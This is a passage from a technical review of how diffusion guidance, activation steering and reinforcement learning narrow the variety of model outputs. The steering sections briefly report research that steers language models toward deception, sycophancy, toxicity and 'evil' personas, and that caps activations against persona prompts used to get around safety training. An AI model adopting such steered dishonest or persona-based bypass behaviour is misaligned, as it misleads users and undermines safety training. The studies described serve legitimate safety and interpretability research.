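*Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already proved a less detailed result for mixtures of Gaussian classes. It showed that guidance lowers the entropy of the output and, if the class centres are nearly uncorrelated, also raises a classifier's confidence in the label. High confidence is a poor guide to quality, though. *Angle Domain Guidance* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that with classes centred at 1 and −1, a sample at 1,000 would get near-perfect confidence despite resembling nothing in the data.

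These results all assume that the network computes both scores perfectly. Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that for any average error, however small, there are classes and slightly wrong scores for which enough guidance sends nearly every sample outside the data. Guided paths enter regions that noisy training pictures almost never reach, so large errors there barely affect the network's average error. The amount of guidance that is enough to cause this failure grows roughly as √(log log(1/ε)), where ε is the average error. Cutting ε from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises that expression only from about 1.2 to 2.3, so better training would offer little protection in this worst case.

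This breakdown gives a practical test for too much guidance. On handwritten digits, the best-looking results came at a guidance strength of w = 3, the largest the researchers tried at which samples didn't swing out and come back. On ImageNet the swing never appeared, even at w = 24, probably because the classes are not neatly separated. The researchers instead checked how far the generated pixels strayed outside the valid range from 0 to 255. The pictures looked best at w = 4, the largest strength at which no pixels left that range, and showed visual oddities at higher strengths. The researchers call this a minimal demonstration, and it covers only a few classes.

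### When the variety disappears

Most prompts fit several quite different pictures, which the two-class examples don't cover. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) therefore models the pictures that fit a prompt as a mixture of several modes, some more common than others. It finds that sampling passes through three stages: direction shift, mode separation and concentration.

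During direction shift, the noise hides everything except the average of the modes, and guidance pulls samples toward (1 + w) times this average. Suppose that 70% of the pictures that fit a prompt lie at +1 and 30% at −1. Their average is 0.4, so with w = 6 guidance pulls samples toward 2.8, well past the common mode and far from the rare one.

During mode separation, each sample settles into one mode. Guidance is neutral here in that each mode keeps a region from which samples flow to it, and part of the weaker mode's region stays the same however strong the guidance is. But after the earlier pull, few samples are still in that region. During concentration, guidance moves the samples within each mode closer together, which removes differences in pose, texture and other details.

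Strong guidance early in generation should remove whole kinds of picture from the output, and strong guidance late should remove detail. Jin, Shi and Gu illustrate the early loss with the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean". Guidance that was strong throughout, or only early, produced mostly rooms with large windows and cool tones, while guidance that was weak early gave more varied layouts and colours.

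To illustrate the late loss of diversity, they ran the generator partway on a prompt for a futuristic city, made small random changes to the unfinished picture, and let it finish. With strong late guidance, the flying cars came out nearly identical in every version. The mean squared difference between versions was 0.0025, compared with 0.0103 with weak guidance throughout. These examples use single prompts chosen to illustrate the theory, so they show that the effects exist but give little evidence of how common they are.

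### Does the distortion survive in real images?

*Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) argues that overshooting occurs mostly in toy examples with few dimensions. It analyses two Gaussian classes whose centres move farther apart as the number of dimensions grows. Guidance pushes a sample toward the right class until its class is settled. After that, the other class is so implausible that the conditional and unconditional scores are equal. Guidance acts through the difference between these scores, so it no longer has any effect, and the remaining steps produce the correct distribution.

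In simulations at w = 15, samples in 2 dimensions overshot and bunched together, but in 200 dimensions the distortion almost disappeared. The relative overshoot in d dimensions is of order 1/√d, so it is about ten times smaller in 200 dimensions than in 2.

Strong guidance visibly distorts pictures, although on this account it should hardly distort even a small colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels, which consists of almost 200,000 numbers. The predicted distortion depends on how early in generation the prompt is assumed to be identifiable from the unfinished picture. In Pavasovic and colleagues' model this happens early, and guidance then has no further effect. Jin, Shi and Gu assume instead that pictures without a prompt form one broad cloud, so the two scores still differ at the end and guidance keeps narrowing the range of pictures.

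Real models seem to lie in between. Pavasovic and colleagues measured the difference between the two scores in working image generators and found that it rises and then decays, as their theory predicts. But in their simulations with two, four and eight classes, the difference grew larger and lasted longer as the number of classes rose. A text prompt has a huge number of near neighbours ("a clean bathroom" and "a bathroom", for instance), which suggests that guidance stays active for much of the process. Their result probably explains why guidance works as well as it does, but it's weaker evidence that strong guidance is harmless.

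Jin, Xiao and colleagues limit the archetype result in another way. They prove that guidance pushes outward the classes at the surface of the data, meaning those whose centre one can separate from all the other centres with a flat plane. When there are only two classes, both are at the surface. With three classes in a row, the middle one is not. If a sample from it strays to the right, the neighbour on the right pushes it back, so guidance makes the middle class more uniform without making it more extreme. (Very strong guidance may be less orderly. Wu and colleagues found that with three classes in a line, the classifier's confidence changes abruptly at a certain strength.)

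This exemption may be rare. A class escapes the outward push only if its centre is a weighted average of other classes' centres. In a space with thousands of dimensions, few specific subjects are likely to meet that condition, though a broad prompt such as "an animal" might. The measurements on Stable Diffusion 3.5 also suggest that outward movement is common. This model generates a compressed vector, which it then decodes into a picture. Jin, Xiao and colleagues found that, on 100 randomly chosen prompts, the vector's average magnitude grew as guidance increased, and the decoded pictures became more saturated.

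### Guidance only in the middle steps

If early guidance reduces the range of pictures a model produces and late guidance removes detail, an obvious remedy is to apply guidance only in the middle of sampling. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed this in 2024. When Pavasovic and colleagues tested it on EDM2, a strong ImageNet model, FID improved from 2.23 to 1.69 and recall from 0.582 to 0.598. The gains were much smaller on text-to-image models, and on one of them recall fell from 0.562 to 0.553.

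Pavasovic and colleagues' variant of guidance adjusts the strength at each step according to how far apart the two scores are. It improved both FID and recall on all five models they tested, which suggests that ordinary guidance does not produce the right distribution.

Jin, Shi and Gu propose a schedule in which guidance strength rises to a peak in the middle steps and then falls. They compared it with constant guidance and with guidance limited to an interval, allowing ten network evaluations per picture. In the table, ImageReward is a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, and a higher diversity score means the pictures are more varied.

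| Schedule | ImageReward, w = 2 | ImageReward, w = 8 | Diversity, w = 2 | Diversity, w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.894 | 0.223 | 1.066 | 1.081 |
| Middle interval only | 0.602 | 0.723 | 1.013 | 1.160 |
| Rising, then falling | 0.859 | 0.932 | 1.092 | 1.223 |

Limiting guidance to an interval made pictures worse and slightly less varied when guidance was mild, but both this schedule and the rising and falling one helped a great deal when guidance was strong. But some of the damage from constant guidance came from taking too few steps. With 20 evaluations and w = 8, constant guidance recovered to an ImageReward of 0.820 and a diversity of 1.201, level with the interval method's diversity of 1.202. The rising and falling schedule kept a modest lead on both measures, at 1.049 and 1.231.

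### Rotation instead of extrapolation

Jin, Xiao and colleagues change the direction of the expected picture while limiting its length. Ordinary guidance extends the difference between the expected pictures with and without the prompt in a straight line, which usually makes the result longer as well as different. Their method measures the angle between the two expected pictures and turns the prompted one further by w times that angle, up to 60 degrees. The result is at most √2 times as long as the original prompted picture.

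They tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with ten network evaluations per image. At w = 1 the two methods were almost equal, with an ImageReward of 0.727 for rotation and 0.711 for ordinary guidance. The scores were 0.970 and −0.142 at w = 9, and 0.940 and −0.659 at w = 14. With each method at its best strength, the gap was much smaller (0.970 against 0.843), and both had an FID of 16.6. So rotation mainly helps when w is badly chosen. An earlier method by Sadat and colleagues reached an ImageReward of 0.966 at its best, with a slightly better FID.

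The 60-degree limit was essential. Without it, ImageReward at w = 7 dropped from 0.970 to −0.782. Rotation, like extrapolation, can evidently go too far, and capping the total change protects the picture. There is less evidence that rotation preserves variety, because the main comparison covers fit to the prompt, predicted preference and FID, but does not separately measure how much pictures for the same prompt differ.

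### Choosing a varied batch

Two methods from 2026 choose better starting noise without changing the guidance formula. The method in *Initialization is Half the Battle* raised diversity at every guidance strength tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but strong guidance still produced less diversity than weak guidance.

Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, measure the variety of a whole batch of pictures at once. Before generating anything, they use the network to predict roughly what picture each starting noise will lead to. They then build a table of the similarities between every pair of predictions and adjust the noise to raise the logarithm of the table's determinant. The determinant is the squared volume that the batch spans, and it approaches zero when any picture is redundant given the others. A second term keeps each prediction close to the original, because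 without it the pictures look cartoonish and have corrupted colours.

For two pictures with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², and the force pushing them apart is 2s / (1 − s²). This force is about 99 when s is 0.99 and 0.2 when s is 0.1, so near-duplicates repel each other far more strongly than distinct pictures do. Adding up the similarities instead would push equally hard in both cases. In a toy test, 80% of the data lay in eight inner clusters and 20% in eight outer ones. Ordinary guidance reached only the inner ring. Another method, based on pairs, recovered the outer ring but left four distorted clusters inside, while the determinant method covered all 16.

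On Stable Diffusion 3, with five pictures for each of 2,000 prompts, the Vendi score rose from 4.25 to 4.40 out of a possible 5, while ImageReward fell slightly, from 1.050 to 1.011. The starting Vendi score is surprisingly high, given that Lee and colleagues show the model's pictures often share nearly the same layout and appearance. The similarity measure behind the score presumably counts small differences as substantial, so the modest gain may understate the visible change.

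Lee and colleagues avoided that problem by testing how useful the pictures were as training data. They trained a classifier to recognise 37 breeds of cat and dog from one real photograph and 16 generated pictures per breed. Accuracy was 17.6% with the real photographs alone, 52.2% with ordinary generated pictures added, and 54.2% with more varied ones added instead. With eight real photographs per breed, both kinds of generated picture gave 71.8% accuracy.

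## Activation steering in language models

In the simplest case, activation steering is exactly an exponential tilt of a language model's next-token distribution. In practice, researchers steer earlier in the computation, where the results are less predictable and strong steering usually produces repetitive nonsense.

### Activations and steering vectors

A language model represents each token of the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, its activation, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the activation. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and part comes from a small network that processes each token separately. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write one layer in two steps, leaving out normalisation:

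h′ = h + attention(h)
next h = h′ + network(h′)

Researchers call the running total h the residual stream. To steer a model, they pick a layer and replace h with h + αv. The steering vector v represents the target, and the coefficient α sets the optimization pressure.

The usual way to make v is a difference of means. Researchers prompt the model to show a trait in one set of replies and to avoid it in another, and record the activations as it writes. Then

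v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

The other common source of steering vectors is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active "features" in a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction, and the rebuilt activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. A feature's direction can serve as a steering vector once someone has worked out what the feature stands for, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

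### Steering just before the output layer

The output layer holds a vector u for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product u·h is the token's logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If someone adds αv just before this layer, and we ignore normalisation, the logit becomes

u·(h + αv) = u·h + α(u·v)

and the probability becomes

p_α(token) = p0(token) × exp(α(u·v)) / Z

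This is exponential tilting with λ = α, and the score is u·v, the alignment between the token's vector and the steering vector.

Suppose a model has written "On Sunday we visited the" and only four tokens can follow. The steering vector stands for bridges, and u·v is 1 for "bridge", 0.5 for "tower" and 0 for the other two. (The numbers are invented.)

| α | museum | park | tower | bridge | Effective number of tokens |
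|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 17.2% | 8.6% | 31.5% | 42.6% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 1.3 |
| 20 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 99.96% | 1.0 |

At α = 5, steering makes token choice more varied because it promotes words that the model seldom used. As α grows further, only the token best aligned with the steering vector remains likely. Because the same vector acts at every position, the model picks that token each time, and the reply becomes one token repeated.

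Tilting each token separately differs from tilting whole replies. The rescaling factor Z depends on the text so far, so the method favors a token that scores well immediately, even if every continuation from it is awkward. Guidance in image generators has a similar weakness because it also acts one step at a time.

Real models also rescale the activation to a standard size before the output layer. When αv is much larger than h, the rescaled activation points almost exactly along v. The model then assigns nearly the same next-token probabilities regardless of the prompt or the text generated so far, though more than one token may still be likely.

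### Why earlier layers are harder to predict

Most researchers steer at the middle layers, where features tend to represent abstract concepts. The later layers process the altered activation nonlinearly, so doubling the steering strength α may not double the effect. Attention also reads the altered activations of earlier tokens, so steering at one position can affect all later positions.

The direction that represents a trait can also change from layer to layer. Izawa and colleagues tracked vectors for six personas, such as "evil" and "humorous", through two small models. The directions turned sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B) and then stayed almost constant. A vector taken from one layer may therefore represent the trait poorly in another.

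Finally, a large α gives the later layers activations unlike any they processed in training. Training did not determine how they should handle such activations, so they are likely to break down.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known example of steering used a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, researchers clamped the feature (held it at a fixed value) at 10 times the highest activation they had observed. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally replied that it had none, but Anthropic reports that with the feature amplified it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

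In May 2024 Anthropic opened a steered version of Claude to the public for 24 hours. According to the company's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to most queries. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It answered a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

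These replies are exaggerated but fluent, and they more or less answer the question. They also suggest a loss of variety, since questions about money, romance and the model's appearance all led to the same subject. Anthropic picked these examples, so they can't show how often the model failed in other ways.

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found it much harder than it had looked in the demonstration. The highest activation observed for the Eiffel Tower feature was 4.77, so the multiples of 5 to 10 that Anthropic used would correspond to an α of about 25 to 50. Below 5, the model behaved normally. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, but its fluency dropped. Above 10, it wrote strings such as "E E E E E", which is broadly consistent with the arithmetic for the output layer, and above 20 the output was almost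 always gibberish.

No single value of α worked for every prompt. When the prompt was "Who are you?", an α of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced gibberish. When the prompt asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower.

### Trait expression rises and then falls

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, looked for the same pattern across 50 behaviours. These covered personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, harmful tendencies such as deception, formatting habits, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged its opposite or neutral behaviour, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They recorded activations at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and steered with the difference between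 the two sets' means, using coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated the replies from 0 to 100 for expression of the behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

The trait ratings rose as the steering coefficient increased to a low or moderate value, then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at large coefficients. A few formatting habits were exceptions and benefited from stronger steering. Average coherence over all trials was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with an ordinary prompt asking for the behaviour.

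The simple tilt wouldn't predict the fall in trait ratings, because the average of u·v keeps rising as α grows. Ratings probably fall because a trait such as extraversion takes whole sentences to express. Once the text has broken down, a judge can't recognise extraversion in it, however well each token aligns with the vector.

GPT-4.1's ratings also can't be used to distinguish a good portrayal from a caricature. Bas and Novak warn that the judge may rate exaggerated replies higher than subtle, realistic ones. If it does, the α with the highest trait rating is higher than the α that gives the most accurate portrayal. Their categories are hard to rank. Stock characters had some of the highest peak ratings as α varied, but in the comparison with prompting they averaged 67.1, compared with 90.8 for personality traits. The rise and fall in ratings as α increases is more dependable, and Louapre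 found the same pattern for mentions of the Eiffel Tower.

Earlier work at Anthropic includes an example in which exaggeration turns into breakdown as steering gets stronger. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, at steering factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, held up fairly well for every feature between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* gives one model's output at three strengths. Without steering, it used both "he" and "she". At a factor of 5, it discussed gender in nursing. At 12, it discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching, contradicted itself and ended with "in't we?"

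Even within the safe range, steering changed behavior that nobody had targeted. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion moved answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration moved them by only 3.9%.

### Steered answers become more alike

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, measured variety directly. They wanted to train classifiers that detect bad behaviour in language models, but well-trained models rarely produce examples of it. So they steered the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open model OLMo 2 toward toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness (making claims that a supplied document doesn't support).

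The researchers made the vectors in four ways, from 128 pairs of examples for each behaviour, and tried ten steering strengths. This gave 320 sets of replies, each to 100 different prompts. One model rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, and another rated its coherence. To measure variety, the researchers compressed each set of replies like a computer file. Replies that repeat one another compress further, so a high compression ratio indicates low variety. They also measured the variety of vocabulary within single replies.

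As steering grew stronger, the targeted behaviour became more common and the replies less coherent. Variety across replies fell in seven of the eight combinations of behaviour and model, with correlations between steering strength and variety as strong as −0.93. It rose only for sycophancy in the smaller model, where the correlation was +0.73. Vocabulary within replies also shrank in seven of the eight combinations, though the change was close to zero for unfaithfulness and toxicity.

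Each reply answered a different prompt, so the result shows that answers to different questions became more alike, as with Golden Gate Claude. It doesn't show that repeated answers to the same question became more alike, as they can after post-training. Compression also measures wording more than meaning. Some of the fall may be due to breakdown, because a model that keeps repeating a phrase produces text that compresses very well.

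The second half of the study tested whether the steered replies were useful for training classifiers. Deshpande and colleagues replaced the bad examples in a classifier's training data with steered ones, then tested the classifier on real, unsteered text. For comparison, they trained classifiers on bad examples obtained by prompting. The best steered data beat prompted data for every behaviour except toxicity, but only 41 of 136 steering set-ups produced data that did so. Picking the set-ups where steering had worked best would have been a mistake, because in the main set of 112, classifiers tended to be worse when the steered replies expressed the behaviour more strongly (correlations of −0.41 for sycophancy and −0.57 for unfaithfulness).

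The harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, which is low if any one of them is low, was a better guide to classifier performance. When diversity was measured as the share of distinct four-word sequences, the correlation was 0.43 for sycophancy and 0.27 for unfaithfulness. Without diversity, the correlations were 0.38 and −0.05. These correlations are modest and come from 28 set-ups per behaviour. In a further 24 set-ups for unfaithfulness that steered a single layer instead of all of them, the correlation was 0.62 to 0.65, depending on the measure of diversity. Training data evidently needs all three qualities to be useful, and data from the strongest steering has only success.

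### What a difference of means leaves out

One explanation for these results is how the steering vector is made. Subtracting the mean activation of dismissive replies from that of compassionate replies leaves only the average difference between the groups. Features that are equally common in both groups cancel, but surface markers such as "I'm so sorry to hear that" can remain. Variation among the compassionate replies is also lost, because their deviations from the group's mean average to zero. If half of them offer practical help and the other half simply listen, the vector contains the midpoint between the two and no information about how the replies differed.

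Adding this vector repeats Brennan's method for drawing caricatures. Starting from the average activation without the trait, steering leads to

mean without + α × (mean with − mean without)

With α = 1, this is the average example of the trait, and a larger α exaggerates everything that distinguishes the trait. Ordinary text seldom starts at exactly the first mean, so if a reply already shows some compassion, even α = 1 overshoots that average.

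This explains exaggeration well but the loss of variety only partly. Adding the same vector to two activations leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the variety must disappear later, possibly through rescaling. If the vector is at right angles to the original activations and four times as long, rescaling the sum to the original length shrinks the differences between activations to about a quarter of what they were. If it is only half as long as the activations, the strength at which Louapre found that behaviour changed abruptly, the differences shrink by only about 11%. So the nonlinear processing in later layers probably matters more at ordinary strengths.

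Some of the evidence fits the averaging explanation. Bas and Novak found that steering did slightly better than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but far worse for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). A convincing imitation of Marie Curie needs different facts for different questions, and an average over many answers can't supply them. For a vegan persona, computing the vector from more examples let the model tolerate stronger steering, presumably because accidental features of individual examples had averaged out.

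Other evidence suggests that averaging isn't essential. Golden Gate Claude had the same fixation, although its vector came from an autoencoder rather than from subtracting means. Two of Deshpande and colleagues' four methods don't subtract means either, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of them, logistic regression, can give nearly the same direction as a difference of means. In all these cases, one fixed vector acts on every token of every reply. Averaging determines what gets exaggerated, and applying the same vector throughout probably causes much of the loss of variety. A direct test would steer each reply with a vector from a different example of the trait and check whether the replies became more varied.

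### Far from the default persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from consultants and debuggers to ghosts and leviathans, and to answer 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for every role that a model played convincingly, then subtracted the mean over all these roles from the mean for the model's normal replies. The resulting direction runs from role-play in general to the helpful assistant that companies train models to be.

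The researchers then steered the models away from the assistant while prompting them to play one of 50 ordinary professional roles. Qwen 3 32B was prompted as a debugger and asked its name. Without steering, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. With some steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With more steering, it called itself C-17 and said it prayed "to the god of the code".

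When steered to the extreme, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B both shifted to mystical, poetic prose. The average of roles such as pirate, ghost and economist doesn't match any one of them, so steering toward it should bring out what the roles have in common that the assistant lacks. The traits farthest from the assistant on this axis include "enigmatic" and "dramatic", which is consistent with that explanation. Qwen, however, often invented a human life, with a birthplace and years of experience, so the effect also depends on what each model associates with not being an assistant.

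The models could move in this direction without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the assistant when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away when the user was emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature. A remedy therefore has to handle both activations that have already drifted and steering that is too strong.

### Smaller pushes and fewer components

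The simplest remedy is to keep the push small relative to the activations. Louapre found the best balance at α = 8.5, roughly half the typical size of an activation at that layer. Activations grow from layer to layer, so an α that suits one layer may be too weak in a later one. Even at the best setting, the steered model was clearly worse than an unsteered model instructed to mention the Eiffel Tower in every reply. On a scale from 0 to 2, the harmonic mean of its scores for mentioning the tower, following instructions and fluency was 0.44, against 1.67 for the prompted model. Clamping the feature instead of adding to it produced more mentions without reducing fluency. Penalizing repeated words and making sampling less random together improved fluency.

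Izawa and colleagues instead limited where steering is applied, because they suspected that steering the whole residual stream also amplifies information unrelated to the persona. They looked for the attention heads (parallel units within each attention layer) whose output contributed most to the persona vectors. In each of two models, the same three heads stood out for all six personas. Disabling the top heads in the most important layers sharply reduced personas induced by a prompt, while coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed stable.

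Steering only those heads came first in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The tests compared the highest average trait rating each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. For a humorous persona in Qwen, steering the three heads reached 60.7, while the usual method of steering the residual stream at the end of a layer reached 17.8. The three exceptions on Llama were attempts to make it more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. In larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, which makes the method harder to apply.

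Their tests also cast doubt on the usual way of finding a safe α. MMLU accuracy moved by no more than 0.5% for all but one persona, even at strengths where the models' writing had already become incoherent. Answering a multiple-choice question takes only one good token. Anthropic's safe range of −5 to 5 rests mainly on MMLU and a similar test, so the safe range for open-ended writing could well be narrower.

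### Steering toward a set point

Another approach moves the activation to a target level instead of by a fixed distance. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B to deceive or dismiss the user, and tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. The steering vector came from a classifier that separates honest from dishonest replies, or compassionate from dismissive ones.

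They compared three methods. The first adds the same vector to the activation at every token. The other two measure the activation's projection, which is how far it lies along the vector, and change it only if it falls on the bad side of the classifier's boundary. The second method moves the projection to a set point near the average for good replies, and the third reflects it across the boundary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dismissive replies average 0, compassionate replies average 10, and the boundary is at 5. The second method would move a projection of 2 to about 10, and the third would move it to 8.

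| Projection before steering | Fixed push of 10 | Set point at 10 | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| 8 | 18 | 8 | 8 |

The fixed push sends the activation that was already compassionate farthest past the average, while the set point and reflection leave it unchanged. These two methods resemble scoring for the right amount of a trait instead of more of it, and they share the drawback of reducing variation. The set point gives every corrected token the same projection, which removes their variation along that direction, while reflection keeps some of it.

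In single replies, all three methods did about equally well at their best settings. Honesty ratings reached roughly 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion 71 to 78, with coherence between 87 and 95. But the fixed push was much more sensitive to the choice of layer and α, and it lowered scores on all three tests of general ability. In conversations of 5 or 10 turns, the fixed push caused the most repetition and reflection the least. The fixed push's coherence also declined from turn to turn in the compassion conversations. These measures cover repetition within a conversation and don't show whether different users would receive more varied replies.

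Herbster and colleagues also compared the meaning of each steered reply with what the same model wrote under a good prompt. The most similar replies came from steering at about the same layers that the judge preferred. This comparison guards against caricature better than a trait rating does, because an exaggerated reply would become less similar to the prompted reply even as its trait rating rose.

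The set-point method and reflection both depend on where the boundary lies. In Llama, activations on neutral text fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the set-point method altered replies that had nothing wrong with them and reduced the model's general ability. Qwen didn't have this problem. Reflection was safer because it barely moves an activation that lies just below the boundary.

Lu and colleagues' version, activation capping, sets a floor. With v as the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and τ as the floor, it replaces h with

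h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

which raises the projection to τ if it has dropped below and otherwise changes nothing. They set τ near the typical value for the assistant and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. A cap can't exaggerate the assistant persona the way a constant push could, but it only helps when the model's normal range is where people want it to stay.

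Setting a target value for one direction leaves the rest of the distribution unspecified. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tries to match more of it. The method records how often each autoencoder feature is active in a set of target texts, then computes a vector that should bring the model's own rates closer to those. It also limits how far the vector may move the rates from those of a broader collection of text. Morise tested the method by steering Llama 3.1 8B toward seven kinds of discussion question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. For four kinds, more than 90% of the questions could be made to match, and for the other three, about 60% to 70%. But fluency still fell at large α. Matching how often each feature occurs also doesn't ensure that the right features occur together, so a model could match every rate and still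 produce replies unlike any of the target texts.

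## Why reinforcement learning concentrates on few answers

Guidance and steering affect a model's output only while they are applied during generation, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model's weights over hundreds or thousands of updates. This training can reduce the variety of answers because its target distribution is already narrow, or because the updates narrow the model further than that target requires. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

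### One training step

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing the result of a maths solution with the known one. One step of GRPO, a widely used algorithm, goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, say eight.
2. The checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
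3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

If two of the eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

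Trainers usually reuse each batch of answers for several updates and limit those updates with a method called clipping. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by about 20% in the direction of its advantage, that token stops contributing to the updates.

### The target under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β, if optimized perfectly, produces the base model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then normalized. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 10⁴³. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen and colleagues, argues that better optimization and more computing power therefore only bring the model closer to giving a single answer at this setting.

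When two answers differ in both reward and base probability, the target makes them equally likely only if

R(b) − R(a) = β × (log p0(a) − log p0(b))

In one simulation, a common answer received a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one received 1. The formula predicted that the model's preference would switch from one to the other at β = 0.132, and in the trained model it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. So β determines which answer the model favors, and they have equal shares at only one value of β.

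RLVR usually gives every correct answer the same reward, so the target keeps their relative odds from the base model. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, uses correct method A 30% of the time and correct method B 10%. Perfect training with a very weak penalty removes the wrong answers and leaves A at 75% and B at 25%, still a ratio of 3 to 1.

Real training often eliminates a rare answer, which is a worse fault than keeping it rare. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. The runs that settled on 2 can't have reached the target, because the target keeps 1 more likely than 2. Something in the training process must have narrowed these models further.

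*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof uses the same formula for the optimum to show that every answer the base model could give keeps a nonzero probability. But an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition, and nobody would ever see it. GX-Chen and colleagues' definition of a varied target, in which all high-reward answers have a high probability, is more useful in practice.

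### Why switching to forward KL is not enough

The usual penalty, KL(q‖p0), is called reverse KL and averages over the trained model's outputs. Forward KL, KL(p0‖q), averages over the base model's outputs and becomes infinite if the trained model gives any of them zero probability. Textbooks often describe reverse KL as seeking one mode and forward KL as covering all modes.

That description comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks under either kind of KL. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore argue that variety depends mainly on the shape of the target. With a forward KL penalty the target is

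q(y) = β × p0(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their base odds. For two answers that are equally likely at first and differ in reward by 0.1, the formulas give the better answer these probabilities:

| Penalty weight β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 71% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 91% |
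| 0.001 | almost exactly 100% | 99.5% |

When the penalty is weak, forward KL concentrates probability much less, but it still leaves the other answer with only 0.5%. The gradient of this objective also doesn't match that of a forward KL divergence toward any fixed target, so the textbook intuition doesn't apply.

Using a true forward KL toward the tilted distribution would mean training the model to imitate examples drawn from that distribution, but drawing them is very hard. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates this by building a target distribution from each group of sampled answers. It attributes collapse to reverse KL, which reinforces the first high-reward answer the model finds. This can be true of how training proceeds even if GX-Chen and colleagues are right about where it ends. But if the target is concentrated, matching it more closely won't add variety, and a target built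 from sampled answers can't include a method that the model never sampled.

### Maximising the average reward alone

Many RLVR runs have no KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) argues that without one, maximising the average reward is enough to cause collapse, even with perfect exploration.

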